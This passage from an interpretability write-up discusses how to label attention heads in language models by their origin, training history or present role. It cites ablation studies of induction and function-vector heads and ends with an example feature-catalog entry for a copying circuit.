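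The trained model learned the new text much faster than a random one. To check whether this came from the circuit's operation or from some trace of English in its weights, Fittschen and colleagues wrote an induction circuit by hand into a random model, using a few statistics from the trained model but none of its weights. After 30 million words, the model with the handmade circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the fully trained model and 88.4 for the random one. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Most of the gap had closed by the time random models formed their own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words.

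### Three labels for one head

Consider one of the Pythia heads with a high induction score early in training and a high function-vector score at the end. A researcher could label it in three ways:

- By its origin: "arose for continuing repeated sequences."
- By its recent history: "kept for carrying the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate."
- By its present role: "functions as a carrier of the task when the finished model answers few-shot prompts."

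The first two labels are about the past. To predict anything about the finished model from them, the researcher has to assume that the head still does what training favored it for. With that assumption, she would expect the following:

| Label | If she ablates the head | On unfamiliar sequences | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Repeated text becomes harder to predict, and few-shot accuracy hardly changes | Strong prefix matching, even on random tokens | The head goes on copying as long as the text repeats itself |
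| Recent history | Few-shot accuracy falls | The head helps with new tasks that resemble those in the training text | The head keeps its role if the new training rewards it, and may lose it otherwise |
| Present role | Few-shot accuracy falls by about the amount she has measured | The head helps with the kinds of task she has tested | No prediction |

The ablations support the recent-history and present-role labels. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, in Yin and Steinhardt's models and in Kapl's. But these experiments removed heads in groups, so they are only indirect evidence about any single head.

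On unfamiliar sequences, the origin label works well for heads that remained induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before but still better than chance. The label works less well for the head that changed, because its induction score has fallen. It is still partly accurate, since function-vector heads typically have higher induction scores than about 90 percent of heads. The present-role label also passed a test on new tasks. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads using 26 tasks and measured the effect of ablating them on 19 others.

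The evidence about further training comes from induction heads and doesn't favor the origin label. Heads stayed in place in Fittschen's models, where copying helped predict the second text as it had the first. In Şahin's ordinary model, many heads reached a high prefix-matching score and then declined, although the text remained just as repetitive. In Singh's two-layer network, the heads stayed but their role changed. The present-role label shouldn't be used to predict how further training will affect a head, because it describes what the head does now, not what the next stage of training will reward.

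The recent-history label is the most useful of the three for someone who plans to continue training, but it has the least support. The function-vector score rose after step 16,000, but that doesn't show that training kept the head *because* it carried tasks. An experiment like Şahin's could test this. Researchers would resume training from a late checkpoint, exclude from the loss the tokens that a function-vector head helps predict, and see whether the head's score declines faster than in a control run. Until then, "now carries tasks, and formerly had a high induction score" is a safer label than "kept for carrying tasks".

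### An entry for a feature catalog

Because Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in groups, their results don't give an effect size for any single head that changed. The circuit in Fittschen's English model has more complete records, so it is a better example of a catalog entry.

The entry has to state what counts as an error, because the "Mrs Potter" case can be judged in two ways. An induction head that promotes "Dursley" there has correctly matched the earlier "Mrs". If its activity means "Dursley came next last time", that activity is accurate. But later layers use it to make "Dursley" more likely, which lowers the loss only when "Dursley" does come next. On a theory like Millikan's, which bases meaning on how a signal is used, the activity means "Dursley comes next", which is false here. The head has still done its job as well as an induction head can, so the entry separates false predictions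 from malfunctions.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Two previous-token heads and four induction heads, together with layer 0, in a 127-million-parameter model that Fittschen and colleagues trained on 100 million words of English |
| Response | On repeated random tokens, the induction head at layer 5, head 8 gives 70% of its attention to the token after the earlier occurrence. In an untrained model, the figure is about 0.6%. |
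| Present role, with effect size | Helps the model learn new English text quickly. After 30 million words, a random model with this circuit copied into it had 79% of the full model's advantage in perplexity. With six random heads in place of the six named ones, it had 37%. Randomizing the circuit in the full model left 6%. |
| Checkpoints examined | The end of the first stage of training, the strongest induction head throughout the second stage, and all 144 heads at the end of the second stage |
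| Training evidence | The circuit also formed when the first text was a sequence of parts of speech, but not when it was a formal language of matching brackets. It kept its position in three runs of further training. Şahin and colleagues showed in a different model that such heads mostly fail to form when training doesn't reward copying. |
| Standard of error assumed | A false prediction: the token that the head promotes does not come next. A malfunction: the head fails to attend to the matching position when there is one. |
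| Claims not supported | That any one of the six heads is responsible for the effect. That the circuit explains few-shot learning. That its advantage lasts, since it had shrunk to about 4% of perplexity after 100 million words. That the second stage kept these heads because they copy. |
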